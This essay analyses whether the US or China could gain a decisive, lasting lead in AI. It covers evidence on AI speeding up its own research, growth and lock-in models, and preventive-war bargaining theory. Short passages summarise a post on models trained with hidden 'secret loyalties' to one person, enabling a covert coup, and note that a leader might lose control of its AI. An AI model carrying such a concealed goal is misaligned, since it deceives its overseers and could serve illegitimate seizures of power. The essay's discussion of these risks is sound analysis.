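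A leap in capability can also fail to show up in loss at all. After pretraining, models go through reinforcement learning, in which they practise tasks and developers strengthen whatever behaviour succeeds. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that pretraining loss does not depend on this stage. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, a difference due largely to reinforcement learning. If these are points on Epoch AI's index, as they appear to be, one change in training method raised capability by more than twice the gap between the best American and Chinese models in late 2025.

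Anthropic made a similar jump with Claude Mythos Preview, its April 2026 model capable of hacking. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* takes its title from the size of the gain. A rival that started level with Anthropic and continued at the old pace would have fallen more than six months behind in two months. Anthropic attributed the gains it could identify to human research. It interviewed the people responsible to confirm that AI had not helped them significantly, but kept the details secret.

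One good idea that the rival lacks can therefore be enough to create a sudden lead, even without recursive self-improvement. But such a lead is easier to lose, since the follower may find or copy the idea and then make the same jump.

### How much of the acceleration AI caused

The most direct evidence on how much AI is speeding up its own development is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which Anthropic gave METR's researchers unusual access. According to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025 (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times), and that AI was probably responsible for most of the increase. METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration.

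Outsiders can check little of this. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that publishing it could help other developers. METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. According to one public figure, Anthropic's staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. METR's Thomas Kwa (2026) calculated from this figure that coding agents had more than doubled each researcher's output. Some of his colleagues disagree, and his calculation assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old.

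*nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread begun in 2024, offers a different explanation. OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced models trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length. Coding agents were then too weak to have caused the speedup. The rate of improvement of Anthropic's models also roughly doubled, but not until late 2025. Each company has therefore accelerated once, and Anthropic may have benefited from reinforcement learning a year later than OpenAI. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), another LessWrong thread, redraws METR's graph and finds that a single jump with Mythos, followed by progress 1.63 times as fast as before, also fits quite well.

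Combining companies' revenues can even show an acceleration that no single company experienced. Todd reports in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold early in 2026. But OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year throughout, and Anthropic tenfold. Total growth sped up because Anthropic came to account for a larger share of the revenue.

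The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that wrote *AI 2027*, accepted METR's assessment and moved its forecasts much earlier. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) took METR's guess that AI caused about 80 percent of a twofold acceleration and concluded that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. All of them now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. By this they mean AI that a company would rather keep than the world's best human researchers. They give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually everything before 2028.

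They reached the 2027 date partly by extending recent trends in AI's research judgement, the share of Anthropic's research that AI does, and how much more productive AI makes Anthropic's staff. These trends gave dates from mid-2027 to mid-2028. They also took their existing model of AI progress and kept only the simulated futures in which AI was speeding up progress 1.7-fold in November 2026. In the median of those futures, the superhuman researcher arrives in February 2027. The forecast moved later when they also required the speed-up to be only 1.2-fold in May.

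The agreement among these methods is weaker evidence than it seems, because most of them use the same company's data. The filtered model also relies on futures to which it had assigned very low probabilities. Less than three months earlier, even its most aggressive version had put the chance of such a speed-up by November below 4 percent. Lifland and his co-authors admit they have not worked out why their model was wrong. Their forecast is a serious warning that AI could automate its own research within a year, but the exact months deserve little weight.

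Automating AI research would also not necessarily start an intelligence explosion. In *Updates from METR report*, Forethought's Tom Davidson (2026) separates the feedback loop into three links: better AI supplies more research labour, more labour increases the total research effort, and more effort produces better AI. He now thinks the first link is much stronger than he did and the third somewhat stronger, but he has changed his mind least about the second. A twofold speed-up without a shortage of compute refutes the most pessimistic views of bottlenecks, but researchers still need chips to test their ideas, and compute could become scarce later. Davidson concludes that full automation is closer than he thought and an explosion moderately more likely, though "far from inevitable".

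Google DeepMind, by contrast, reported in October 2026 that its own AI progress had not sped up significantly, according to Decrypt, even though AI wrote most of its production code. Its internal index of capability had risen at a steady rate, and a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88 percent of code changes. By late November, according to The News International, the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, was calling recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains. The lab may have changed quickly, or Kavukcuoglu may have been counting help that was too small to be significant in the October study. The study is better evidence because it rests on measurements, while a chief executive has reasons to advertise progress. It also shows that having AI write most of the code does not guarantee faster research.

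Progress has probably accelerated at both OpenAI and Anthropic, and AI probably explains some of the acceleration at Anthropic. No one has yet shown that b exceeds 1. Ord warns that we cannot tell from returns observed over a limited period whether a process will explode. Even if growth were 10 percent one month, 20 percent the next and 30 percent the month after, and kept rising in that pattern, it would never reach a date at which it exploded. But the balance between two countries changes before anyone can settle the question. If progress has doubled in speed for any reason, a six-month lag now represents as much progress as a 12-month lag did before.

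### Mazarr's case for gradual and uneven progress

Michael Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, thinks neither country will face a moment when the other can suddenly dominate it. He expects superintelligence to emerge from "a thousand incremental steps" over a longer period than some enthusiasts predict. He also expects progress to be uneven. AI may excel in some fields while advancing slowly in biology, scientific discovery and strategic decisions, where causes interact in complicated ways. Advances may also take years to have an effect, because scientists have to validate discoveries and factories have to make products. He thinks developers will need several new approaches, not just larger versions of today's models, which will make progress even more uneven.

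Much of the evidence supports his view that AI abilities are uneven. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the tests useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Reinforcement learning works best where a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics and coding, and is harder to apply to choosing a research direction. METR expects time horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work.

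But unevenness does not always protect the country that is behind. Two countries could be level on average while one was far ahead in the field that mattered most in a war, and the leader's weakness in other fields would do little to reassure a rival that feared a single decisive weapon. Hacking is a likely candidate for such a lead, because a program can check whether an attack worked. Parts of AI research can be checked in a similar way, so AI could speed up its own development before it was much use to the military.

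Mazarr is less convincing about speed. The number of steps does not determine how long they take. If each step improves capability by 1 percent, a thousand steps multiply it by about 21,000, and those steps could take ten years or one. The GPT-4o and Mythos examples also suggest that some steps are large. His essay predates OpenAI's loss data and METR's assessment of Anthropic, which both make a long, smooth transition less likely than it must have seemed when he wrote.

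His argument about delays in the physical world holds up better. If a superhuman AI designed a better missile interceptor tomorrow, engineers would still need to test it and factories would need to build hundreds. Even if the designs improved every week, deployed hardware would improve only as fast as industry could test and build it. AI would need to automate factories as well as laboratories before a six-month lag in models became an enormous gap in weapons. These delays offer much less protection against software-only attacks.

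Mazarr admits that a single profound threshold on the way to superintelligence would change his conclusions, and that believing in such a threshold matters as much as whether it exists. He thinks leaders on both sides will see that progress is gradual and stay calm. That became harder to assume in September, when Amodei wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. A rival could find that alarming without believing in infinite growth (see "Why an expected shift in power can lead equals to war").

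### When near-equality today predicts near-equality next year

Forecasting next year's balance requires knowing both the lag and how fast the leader will be improving by then. If time horizons still double every 3.6 months in late 2027, a six-month lag will mean that the leader's time horizon is 3.2 times the follower's. If AI has doubled the pace again by then, the same lag will mean a ratio of 10, and the follower would have to cut its lag to three months to keep the ratio at 3.2. China has stayed about seven months behind on average since 2023, which is impressive, but if the pace doubles, the ratio will grow even if China maintains that lag.

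Automated research could also lengthen the lag. Until recently, progress depended heavily on talented people, whom China has in large numbers. AI researchers run on chips, and the United States has several times as many as China. In the economists' model, research speed is proportional to compute raised to the power λ. If λ is 1/2, a country with ten times the compute of another would progress 3.2 times as fast once AI did all the research. Suppose two such countries began level, and the one with more compute doubled its capability every 3.6 months. The other would double every 11.4 months, and after a year it would be almost five times less capable. The gap grows even with b = 1, because the two countries are no longer on the same path.

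The follower's best defence is copying. It can get the leader's ideas through papers, departing employees, distillation and espionage, which helps explain why China has stayed close behind despite its shortage of chips. Lifland and his co-authors expect that if an American company trained a superhuman researcher soon, China could probably steal the recipe and perhaps the model itself. China would still lack the chips to run what it copied at the leader's scale.

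Near-equality today is a good guide to next year's balance when people still do most of the research, new methods spread within months, and military power depends mainly on factory-built equipment. Military power still largely depends on such equipment, except in hacking. That people do most of the research is becoming less true at Anthropic and perhaps elsewhere. Outsiders can't easily judge how fast methods spread, since companies keep their most valuable ones secret. OpenAI's pretraining began to improve seven times as fast in February 2026, but the public did not see the figures until November. Ord suggests requiring leading labs to report how long each generation of models takes them. Governments would learn more about next year's balance from that number than from another comparison of benchmark scores.

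## Whether a first mover could make its lead permanent

A country can be far ahead in AI for a year and then lose its lead. Lock-in, a practically irreversible advantage, requires the leader's AI to become much more capable than its rival's. The leader also has to turn that capability into economic or military power, and the rival has to fail to copy the AI in time. In most accounts, the leader then has to act to stop the rival from recovering.

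*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) calls the belief in this chain the dominance doctrine. Its adherents expect AI to take over AI research, after which any lead would grow by itself. They expect the leader to develop weapons that could cheaply disarm its rivals, and to use or threaten force to shut down every other AI programme. If each of these four links had a 50 percent chance of holding, given that the earlier ones held, the whole chain would have about a 6 percent chance. The real chance could be much higher, because one extremely capable AI might help with all four.

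### Turning a better model into power

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that an AI able to dominate today's world might not dominate a world where a rival's AI is only one step behind. For example, a future AI might plan an air attack that no present-day defence could stop, but a rival one step behind would have used its own AI to improve its defences.

If this is right, a country needs to be many steps ahead, and how many months ahead that is depends on the pace of progress. Suppose it needs a lead of 15 steps. If each step takes two months, it must be 30 months ahead of its rival. If each takes 12 days, six months is enough. The objection is strong if AI progresses at about its present speed and much weaker if there is an intelligence explosion. It also assumes that no single step brings a decisive weapon (see "Whether a lead in AI could overcome nuclear deterrence").

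The leader must then put its AI to use. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite work by Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe, who concluded from the history of earlier general-purpose technologies that AI is unlikely to bring military dominance quickly. Armies would still need large numbers of drones and other weapons, and robotics has advanced more slowly. *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a RAND study (Sytsma 2026), gives construction times of 2.5 to 6.5 years for chip factories and 1.25 to 5.5 years for data centres. These delays, and those of testing and training, give the follower limited protection. If both countries need three years to build a weapon and one starts two years earlier, it still gets the weapon two years earlier. But the follower does get some warning. It can see a factory going up, prepare a defence and perhaps steal the design before production begins. It gets no such warning of an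 attack that consists only of software.

The political scientist Alex Weisiger (2025), in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, expects AGI to bring military advantages, but thinks they will be uncertain and easy to overstate. In *Superpowers and AGI*, an August 2026 report from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, Jacob Stokes argues that AGI will not automatically make a country dominant. He sets out ways Washington or Beijing could gain or lose power as AGI emerges. A country that built AGI first could lose power if it was also the first to suffer mass unemployment or a serious accident, while its rival watched and learned.

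### Whether rivals could copy the leader in time

The quickest way to catch up is to steal a model's weights, the numbers learned in training that make up the finished model. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe five security levels, of which only the fifth would keep out a determined attack by a well-resourced state. Observers generally put AI companies at level two or three, and the companies could not reach level four or five within a few months.

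A follower can also distil the leader's model, read published research or hire people who know the leader's methods. Segal reports that China trains close to half of the world's top-tier AI researchers, while the United States attracts the most talented, so some people who know American methods have ties to both countries. A follower can make the same discovery independently too, which is easier once it knows that an approach works. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that if extra compute and data bring diminishing returns, advancing the frontier is harder than catching up to it.

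Copying still takes time. Suppose a country needs three months to steal a model, install it and learn to use it well. If capability doubles every seven months, the leader will be about 1.3 times as capable as the thief by then. If it doubles every month, the leader will be eight times as capable, and the thief will have to steal a newer model.

Theft may also become harder. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* argues that once AIs have replaced human researchers, no people will be left who know the secrets and could leak them. The commenter also expects the country with better AI to be much harder to hack. This would make spying more difficult, but some people would presumably still supervise the AIs and have access to the data centres. Companies would also have to be sure that the AIs themselves would not leak anything.

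Anthropic thinks copying will fail if Washington closes the loopholes, because "compute advantage compounds into algorithmic advantage". A large supply of chips allows more experiments, and it also makes each better algorithm worth more, because every chip can then do more. On this view, Chinese labs cannot make up for a shortage of chips with better algorithms.

Better algorithms widen a country's lead only if it finds more of them and keeps enough of them secret. If one country has 11 times as many chips as another and both learn of an algorithm that doubles what a chip can do, the ratio is still 11 to one. So far, secrecy has not worked very well, since Chinese labs have stayed close with far fewer chips. Anthropic's own explanation for this implies that copying has roughly cancelled the compounding of the leader's gains.

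Amadori and his co-authors quote an old Anthropic pitch to investors, reported by TechCrunch, which predicted that companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles". That prediction will be tested from 2027 onwards. But Anthropic's *2028* treats a near-tie with China as a real possibility, and even the lead of 12 to 24 months that it hopes to "lock in" would be a steady head start rather than a permanent advantage.

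### Whether one country could outgrow the rest of the world

The country ahead in AI might be able to gain a decisive advantage without attacking or threatening anyone, by growing until its economy was far larger than all the others combined. Tom Davidson considers this possibility in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025). He describes the post as speculative and holds its conclusions lightly.

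The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output. If AI and robots let its economy double every year while the rest of the world grew by 3 percent, its share would reach 56 percent after two years and 99 percent after about nine. But if other countries also began doubling every year after the first two years, the American share would stay at 56 percent. With steady exponential growth, a short head start brings a larger share but not complete dominance. The share would keep rising only if growth sped up as the economy got bigger, or if others could not adopt the same technology.

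Sytsma's study examines when such a gap closes and when it widens. In simplified form, with plenty of hardware, its central equations are

dx/dt = −fx + pz

dz/dt = qx − gz

Here x is the leader's advantage in the quality of its AI, and z is its advantage in how widely its economy uses AI. Both are zero when the countries are equal. These advantages fade at rates f and g, respectively, as the follower catches up. The number p measures how strongly wider use improves the AI, for example by generating data, and q measures how strongly better AI encourages wider use.

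If both advantages would fade on their own, they grow only when pq is greater than fg. Suppose f and g are both 0.2, so that each advantage would halve in about three and a half years on its own. The leader's advantage then disappears if p and q are both 0.1, but grows if they are both 0.3, even though the follower never stops copying. A lead can therefore become self-reinforcing without an intelligence explosion. In Sytsma's equations, an explosion corresponds to a negative f, which makes the gap in quality widen by itself.

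A shortage of chips limits how widely the leader can use AI, which helps the follower. But a richer leader can invest more in chips, use more AI and become richer still. Sytsma calls this a reinvestment loop, and it resembles Anthropic's argument about compute.

Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations with randomly chosen values. The countries converged in about a fifth of them. In about half, the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years. A leader that much richer could spend a tenth of its income on hardware, which would be ten times the follower's entire income.

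About half of Sytsma's roughly 4,000 simulations reached a hundredfold gap, but that does not mean the outcome has a 50 percent chance. The share depends on the range Sytsma chose for the rate at which the quality gap changes. In five eighths of that range, the gap widens by itself, so most simulations had an intelligence explosion built in. Of the roughly 2,500 that did, 1,942 reached a hundredfold gap. Of the roughly 1,500 that did not, only 82 reached it, and 80 of those relied on the reinvestment loop. In this model, an advantage in compute can produce lasting dominance without self-improving AI, but it rarely does.

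Sytsma also let the follower restrict the leader's access to hardware and slow its research once the leader was five times as rich. The strongest version of this policy prevented a hundredfold gap in 93 percent of cases without an explosion, but in only 12 percent of cases with one. For China, this would mean holding back the United States, perhaps by withholding gallium and rare earths. The LessWrong commenter likewise expects a leader to outgrow the world only if others don't attack it or impose a very strong trade embargo.

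The model leaves out alliances and most other political reactions. It also assumes that AI can do all human work and stays under control. Sytsma acknowledges that even a hundredfold gap in income would not necessarily let the leader coerce its rival. North Korea's ability to deter the United States suggests the same.

### Keeping a rival down

A leader could try to make its advantage permanent by controlling what its rival needs. Janet Egan and Michelle Nie argue in CNAS's newsletter *Sharper* (2026) that restricting chips limits what China can buy today, while restricting chipmaking equipment limits what it can produce for years. But equipment controls work only until the rival builds its own equipment, and they give it a strong reason to do so.

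Leopold Aschenbrenner hopes for a bargain with China. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, he argues that only American leadership can realistically produce a non-proliferation regime. Under his proposed terms, quoted by Amadori and his co-authors, once it was clear that America would win, it would promise to stay out of China's affairs and to share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence, and China would accept limits on its own AI. This would be less violent than a disarming strike, but China would have to trust a promise that it could no longer enforce.

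A first mover's remaining option is to keep its lead by force. In a post for Convergence Analysis, a research group, Mateusz argues that being much stronger than an opponent is not enough to impose one's will on it. The United States was far stronger than its opponents in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq, but still failed to get the governments it wanted. His more extreme example is North Sentinel, a small island in the Bay of Bengal whose inhabitants have stone-age technology and have repeatedly driven off outsiders.

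These examples suggest that remaking another country's politics is hard, but they are weaker evidence that stopping its AI programme would be. Destroying data centres is much easier than governing a hostile population. India could occupy North Sentinel but chooses not to. As Mateusz says himself, his point holds only if the leader cares about the moral objections. China's nuclear weapons are a better reason to doubt that force would work against it.

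Past empires eventually fell, but a leader that overcame all these obstacles might be able to use AGI to make its dominance last. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022) argue in *AGI and Lock-in* that an institution could store an exact record of its goals, use AGI to interpret and pursue them, and rely on AGI to prevent disruption. They think it could then last for millions of years. They list what has made past regimes unstable, including foreign intervention, the ageing and death of rulers, and changes in technology or society that favoured new values. An AI does not age, and it could watch for rebellion without tiring.

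The argument is about what would be technically possible, not what is likely. It assumes that the institution already has enough power to defend itself against outsiders. It therefore explains how a decisive lead could last, but gives no reason to think that a lead of a few months would become decisive.

### The American atomic monopoly

The United States had a monopoly on the most powerful weapon in the world from July 1945, when it tested the first atomic bomb, until August 1949, when the Soviet Union tested its own. The United States had an excellent opportunity to make its lead permanent but did not, which suggests that a first mover does not naturally do so.

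American leaders could have tried to make their nuclear lead permanent by attacking Soviet nuclear facilities, threatening to bomb Soviet cities unless Moscow gave up its programme, or building bombs much faster. The philosopher Bertrand Russell suggested threatening war to make the Soviet Union accept international control of atomic energy.

After the Second World War, the United States demobilised most of its army and built atomic bombs slowly. It had nine in mid-1946, 13 a year later and about 50 in mid-1948. In 1946 it offered to place atomic energy under an international authority and eventually give up its bombs, but Moscow rejected the plan. When the Soviet Union blockaded West Berlin in 1948, the United States supplied the city by air. It also sent bombers to Britain, but they could not carry atomic weapons.

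The United States tried to keep other countries from copying the atomic bomb. During the war, Washington and London began buying up the world's known uranium, much as Washington now restricts advanced chips. General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, thought the Soviet Union might need 20 years to build a bomb, but it took four. The Soviets found uranium in Central Asia and Eastern Europe, and Klaus Fuchs, a physicist on the American project, gave them the design that their first bomb closely copied. Shortly before the Soviet test in 1949, American intelligence still thought mid-1953 was the most likely date.

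Mateusz writes that the Manhattan Project and the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki caused the Soviet Union to develop nuclear weapons. The Soviet programme had already begun during the war, but Stalin greatly expanded it after Hiroshima. The United States therefore shortened its own lead, at least a little, by building and using the bomb.

The American atomic monopoly shows that a leader may have neither the will nor the means to exploit its advantage. The American arsenal was weaker than it looks today and did not yet give the United States a decisive lead. In May 1949 a committee of American officers concluded that dropping all the bombs in the current war plan on 70 Soviet cities would not by itself make the Soviet Union surrender or stop its army from advancing into Western Europe.

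Lock-in is more likely with AI than it was with the atomic bomb in two respects. AI can help build its successor, which a bomb could not do, and a leader can copy a finished model onto every chip it owns within days, while American factories took years to produce a large stockpile of bombs. But trying to lock in a lead would be riskier now, because America's rival has hundreds of nuclear weapons. If the United States did not try under Truman, when the Soviet Union had none and could not retaliate against American cities, it is hard to see why it would try today. A president might do so out of fear that the AI lead, unlike the atomic one, would be the last chance for either side.

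### Whether parity could entrench two regimes

Rough parity would stop either country from imposing a permanent order on the whole world, but each could still impose one at home. Finnveden and his co-authors list foreign intervention among the things that have brought down governments in the past, and mutual vulnerability makes such intervention much less likely. If AI also made rebellion hopeless and let rulers choose AI successors that shared their goals, parity might preserve both regimes indefinitely.

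Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* describes a more distant way a first mover could keep its lead. If defence became permanently easier than attack, whoever held something at the start could keep it for ever. The essay's example is the settlement of other star systems, where the first division might determine the final one. Strong defences make parity safer, but they would then also make the division of power at that moment harder to change.

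Two entrenched regimes would still be better than one in some respects. People could compare them, and some could move from one to the other. Competition would push each government to adopt new technology, which has often undermined old regimes. Neither government could impose a terrible mistake on everyone. These advantages would disappear if the two agreed to leave each other alone and jointly keep everyone else from developing advanced AI. An agreement between equals could thus produce a global lock-in even if neither had won the race.

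A modest American lead would only delay automated repression in China. To prevent it, Washington would have to change China's government, either by overcoming its nuclear deterrent or by persuading its leaders to step down.

### Who would control a decisive lead

"America wins" could mean that control of the most powerful AI rests with Congress and the courts, a president, a few company executives or nobody. Mateusz warns that a race could concentrate power in a small ruling class and erode the democracy it was supposed to protect. Amadori and his co-authors also note that the winning state might not remain internally stable.

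Such a group could seize power covertly. *Here Are The Pathways*, a LessWrong post, lists secret loyalties among the ways AI could enable a coup. A developer could train a model with a hidden goal of serving one person, and the government and army could then adopt the model without knowing about the goal. The post proposes audits for such loyalties, but says the problem was formulated only recently and has had little experimental study.

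Anthropic's fear that AI could free authoritarian governments from needing human enforcers also applies to the United States, because that need protects democracies too. Anyone attempting a coup in Washington today would need thousands of soldiers and officials to obey illegal orders. A leader who controlled enough AI would need far fewer. Elections and courts make an American lead safer than a Chinese one only as long as they can restrain the people who control the AI.

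A first mover might lose control of its AI. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that a decisive advantage belongs to a country only if its people remain in charge of the AI. An intelligence explosion would widen the lead fastest but leave the least time to check whether the AI still followed instructions. The winning government would therefore be least certain to benefit under the conditions most likely to make its lead permanent.

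They use a points example to show how such doubts change the value of racing. At first, a country gets 4 points for racing alone and 3 if neither country races, so racing scores higher even against a rival that holds back. They then lower the score for racing alone to 3 because a decisive lead may be unattainable, and racing against such a rival no longer scores higher. Doubts about who would control the lead could lower that score further. But a country gets 1 point if both race and 0 if it alone holds back, so even after the reduction, a government that is sure its rival will race has a reason to race too.

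## Why an expected shift in power can lead equals to war

Two equally strong countries can both prefer peace and still fight if one of them expects to be much weaker soon. An attack made for this reason is called preventive. This danger supports one argument for parity, that seeking a decisive lead provokes a rival. But it is also a reason against relying on parity, because a country that expects to lose its equal position has the same reason to attack.

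### The promise a rising country cannot keep

War destroys lives and wealth, so two governments that agree on who would probably win should be able to find a settlement that both prefer to fighting. James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) gives two main reasons why they might fail. They may misjudge each other, because each has a motive to bluff about its strength and resolve. Even if they understand each other, they may be unable to trust each other to keep a deal. Preventive war results from this second difficulty, known as the commitment problem.

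A rising country might promise not to exploit its future strength, to avoid being attacked while it is still weak, but no court can enforce that promise. Once it is stronger it can demand more, and the declining country, foreseeing this, may prefer to fight now. In Fearon's account, the declining country fears the peace it will have to accept later, even if it doesn't fear an invasion.

Fearon's main example is Germany in 1914. German leaders feared what a stronger Russia would do in the Balkans, where its interests clashed with those of their ally, Austria-Hungary. Russia might have gained by promising restraint, but nobody could have enforced the promise, so there was little point in offering it. Fearon does not think this fear alone caused the First World War. German leaders seem to have hoped that Russia would give way over Serbia, and fear of decline made them more willing to risk a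 refusal. A government that expected to fall behind in AI might likewise take a risk over Taiwan that it would otherwise avoid.

In Fearon's model, an expected shift in power can lead to war even when each side knows exactly what the other wants and neither is unusually greedy. An American president could sincerely plan to use a lead in AI generously, but Beijing would still have to consider what later presidents could demand.

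The declining country has a commitment problem too. If it could convince its rival that it would fight next year rather than give in to new demands, its bargaining position would not get worse and it would have no reason to attack now. Nuclear weapons make such a threat believable when a country's survival is at stake, but they do much less to protect its influence over trade or distant islands.

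### A worked example

Suppose two equally strong countries share a benefit worth 1 a year. Each values next year's benefit at 90 percent of this year's (a discount factor of 0.9), so the whole future is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …, or 10. The winner of a war would take the whole benefit from then on. If the country that expects to decline attacks now, it has an even chance of winning and can expect 5 minus its losses from fighting, c.

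If it waits, the most its rival can offer this year is the whole benefit, worth 1. Next year the rival will have a higher chance of winning, p, and will concede only enough to keep the declining country from fighting. That amount is 10(1 − p) − c, or zero if the sum is negative. Waiting is therefore worth at most

1 + 0.9 × max(0, 10(1 − p) − c)

If c is 1.5, attacking is worth 3.5. Waiting is worth 3.7 if p is 55 percent and 3.25 if p is 60 percent. Attacking becomes the better choice when p reaches about 57 percent, a shift of seven percentage points from even odds.

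Fearon's general condition gives the same answer. If the rival's chance of winning is p₁ now and p₂ next year, and the discount factor is δ, the declining country attacks when

δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)²

as long as the rival cannot simply take everything next year.

Moderate costs do little to prevent this war. If fighting cost nothing, the declining country would do better to attack once p passed 56 percent. If fighting cost 3.9, that threshold would be 60 percent. The threshold rises so little because a higher cost also weakens the declining country's bargaining position next year, when its rival can exploit its reluctance to fight. But if c is 4 or more, attacking is worth at most 1, which the rival can match by giving up this year's benefit, so no shift in power, however large, makes war the better choice.

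That conclusion depends on what the declining country expects to happen if it waits. So far, the worst outcome of waiting has been getting nothing. Suppose instead that the country expects to be subjugated if it either waits or loses a war, and that subjugation is worth −20. Attacking gives it an even chance of 10 or −20, minus the harm from fighting, c, for an expected value of −5 − c. Waiting gives it 1 + 0.9 × (−20), or −17. Attacking now is therefore better than waiting whenever c is below 12.

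Nuclear weapons should therefore deter a government that expects only worse bargains, but they may not deter one that expects to be conquered or overthrown. Even that government should wait if it puts its losses from nuclear war at 30, but it might still try something smaller, such as a strike on data centres. If the strike had a 20 percent chance of starting a nuclear war, the expected loss from such a war would be 6, and the strike would look worthwhile if it was as likely to succeed as the war in the example.

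### Sudden shifts and slow ones

The speed of a shift in power matters as much as its size. In the first example, the declining country loses 1.5 by fighting. If its rival's chance of winning jumps from 50 to 90 percent in one year, it should attack. If that chance rises by four percentage points a year for ten years, it should never attack. In the first year, attacking is worth 3.5 and waiting is worth up to 3.8, because the rival can concede enough that year to make up for the four-point drop in the declining country's chance of winning.

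Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, found that large, rapid shifts in power underlie several apparently different causes of war. In his version of the model, war destroys a share d of everything the two countries could divide, and the declining country makes the offers. If both countries care enough about the future, the declining one fights when its rival's chance of winning is about to rise by more than d/(1 − d).

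| Share of the benefits that war destroys | Smallest shift that leads to war |
|---|---|
| 5% | 5 points |
| 10% | 11 points |
| 20% | 25 points |
| 30% | 43 points |

Two equals each start with a 50 percent chance of winning a war, so the largest possible shift is 50 points. If war would destroy more than a third of what the countries are fighting over, even that shift is too small to cause one. Greater destruction deters war more steadily here than in Fearon's version because the declining country, which makes the offers, keeps everything saved by avoiding war. In both versions, though, fighting to avoid a worse bargain later may be worthwhile only if the war would not be very destructive.

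Whether a shift in power counts as rapid depends on how quickly governments can adjust their bargains. An arms treaty can take years to negotiate, while AI can improve a great deal in a few months (see "How suddenly one side could pull ahead"), so progress that seems gradual to engineers may still be too fast for diplomats to keep up with.

A rising country can sometimes avoid an attack by giving away part of its new strength. Fearon notes that when European powers gained territory, others expected compensation and sometimes got it. The joint laboratory that Goldstein and Salib propose would work similarly, because the two countries would share any lead it produced.

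A concession that makes the other side stronger can create a new commitment problem. In 1939 Finland refused to give Stalin a few small islands that he seems to have wanted for the defence of Leningrad, largely because the Finns expected him to use them to press for more. War followed. In the models that Fearon and Powell analyse, such concessions can keep the peace if each shifts the balance of power only a little, but fail if one shifts it a lot. A country that sells chips in batches can stop if the buyer breaks its word, but it cannot take back a frontier model once it has handed over the weights.

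Powell also describes a reason for war that needs no shift in power. If keeping the peace means paying for arms forever, a country may do better by fighting. Slantchev (2005), in *The Causes of War*, calls this the costs of peace. Suppose each country in the example keeps half the benefit but must spend 0.2 a year to avoid falling behind. Peace is then worth 0.3 a year, or 3 in all, while a war that costs 1.5 and ends the rivalry is worth 3.5. Nuclear weapons make such a war far too destructive to be worthwhile for the United States and China. But if both can maintain parity only by racing as fast as they can, each government has a constant reason to look for a way to end the race without heavy losses.

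### Whether equality has kept the peace

According to balance-of-power theory, wars are less likely when strength is evenly spread, because no country can be confident of winning. But the political scientist A. F. K. Organski, who introduced power-transition theory in 1958, argued that war is least likely when one country is clearly dominant, and that the danger comes when a dissatisfied challenger catches up with it. If he is right, an American lead in AI would be safer than parity.

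Organski and Jacek Kugler tested the theory in *The War Ledger* (1980). They looked at 20 cases, each a pair of leading powers at some time between 1860 and 1975, and measured strength by national output.

| Relationship between the two powers | Cases | Major wars |
|---|---|---|
| Unequal | 4 | 0 |
| Equal, neither overtaking the other | 6 | 0 |
| Equal, one overtaking the other | 10 | 5 |

The six pairs that stayed equal were as peaceful as the four unequal ones, although these results are often taken as evidence against equality. War occurred only when one country was overtaking the other, and in only half of those cases. This is roughly what we would expect from the commitment problem. But there are only 20 cases, and the conflicts include the two world wars, so a few different judgements about which countries to include could change the result.

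The political scientist Graham Allison's better-known count, in *Destined for War* (2017), covers 16 cases over 500 years in which a rising power threatened to displace a ruling one. Twelve ended in war. Allison chose only cases in which power was shifting, so his count cannot show how dangerous a stable balance is. Both of his cases since 1945, the Cold War and Germany's rise within Europe, ended without war. This suggests that nuclear weapons may have made war less likely, but two cases are too few to establish it.

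The theories also disagree about who attacks. Organski expected the challenger to start the war. In Fearon's model, a challenger should wait because it will be stronger later, while the declining country has reason to attack before it weakens further. If Fearon is right, China would be most dangerous when it expected to fall behind, and the United States when it expected China to catch up.

### The American debate over attacking China's nuclear programme

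In the early 1960s, President Kennedy and his advisers seriously considered a preventive attack on China's nuclear facilities, either by bombing them or by sending paramilitary forces. American officials also raised the subject with Taiwan's leaders, according to declassified documents reported by the National Security Archive (2001). Burr and Richelson, in *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (2000), describe a huge intelligence effort to find out what China was building.

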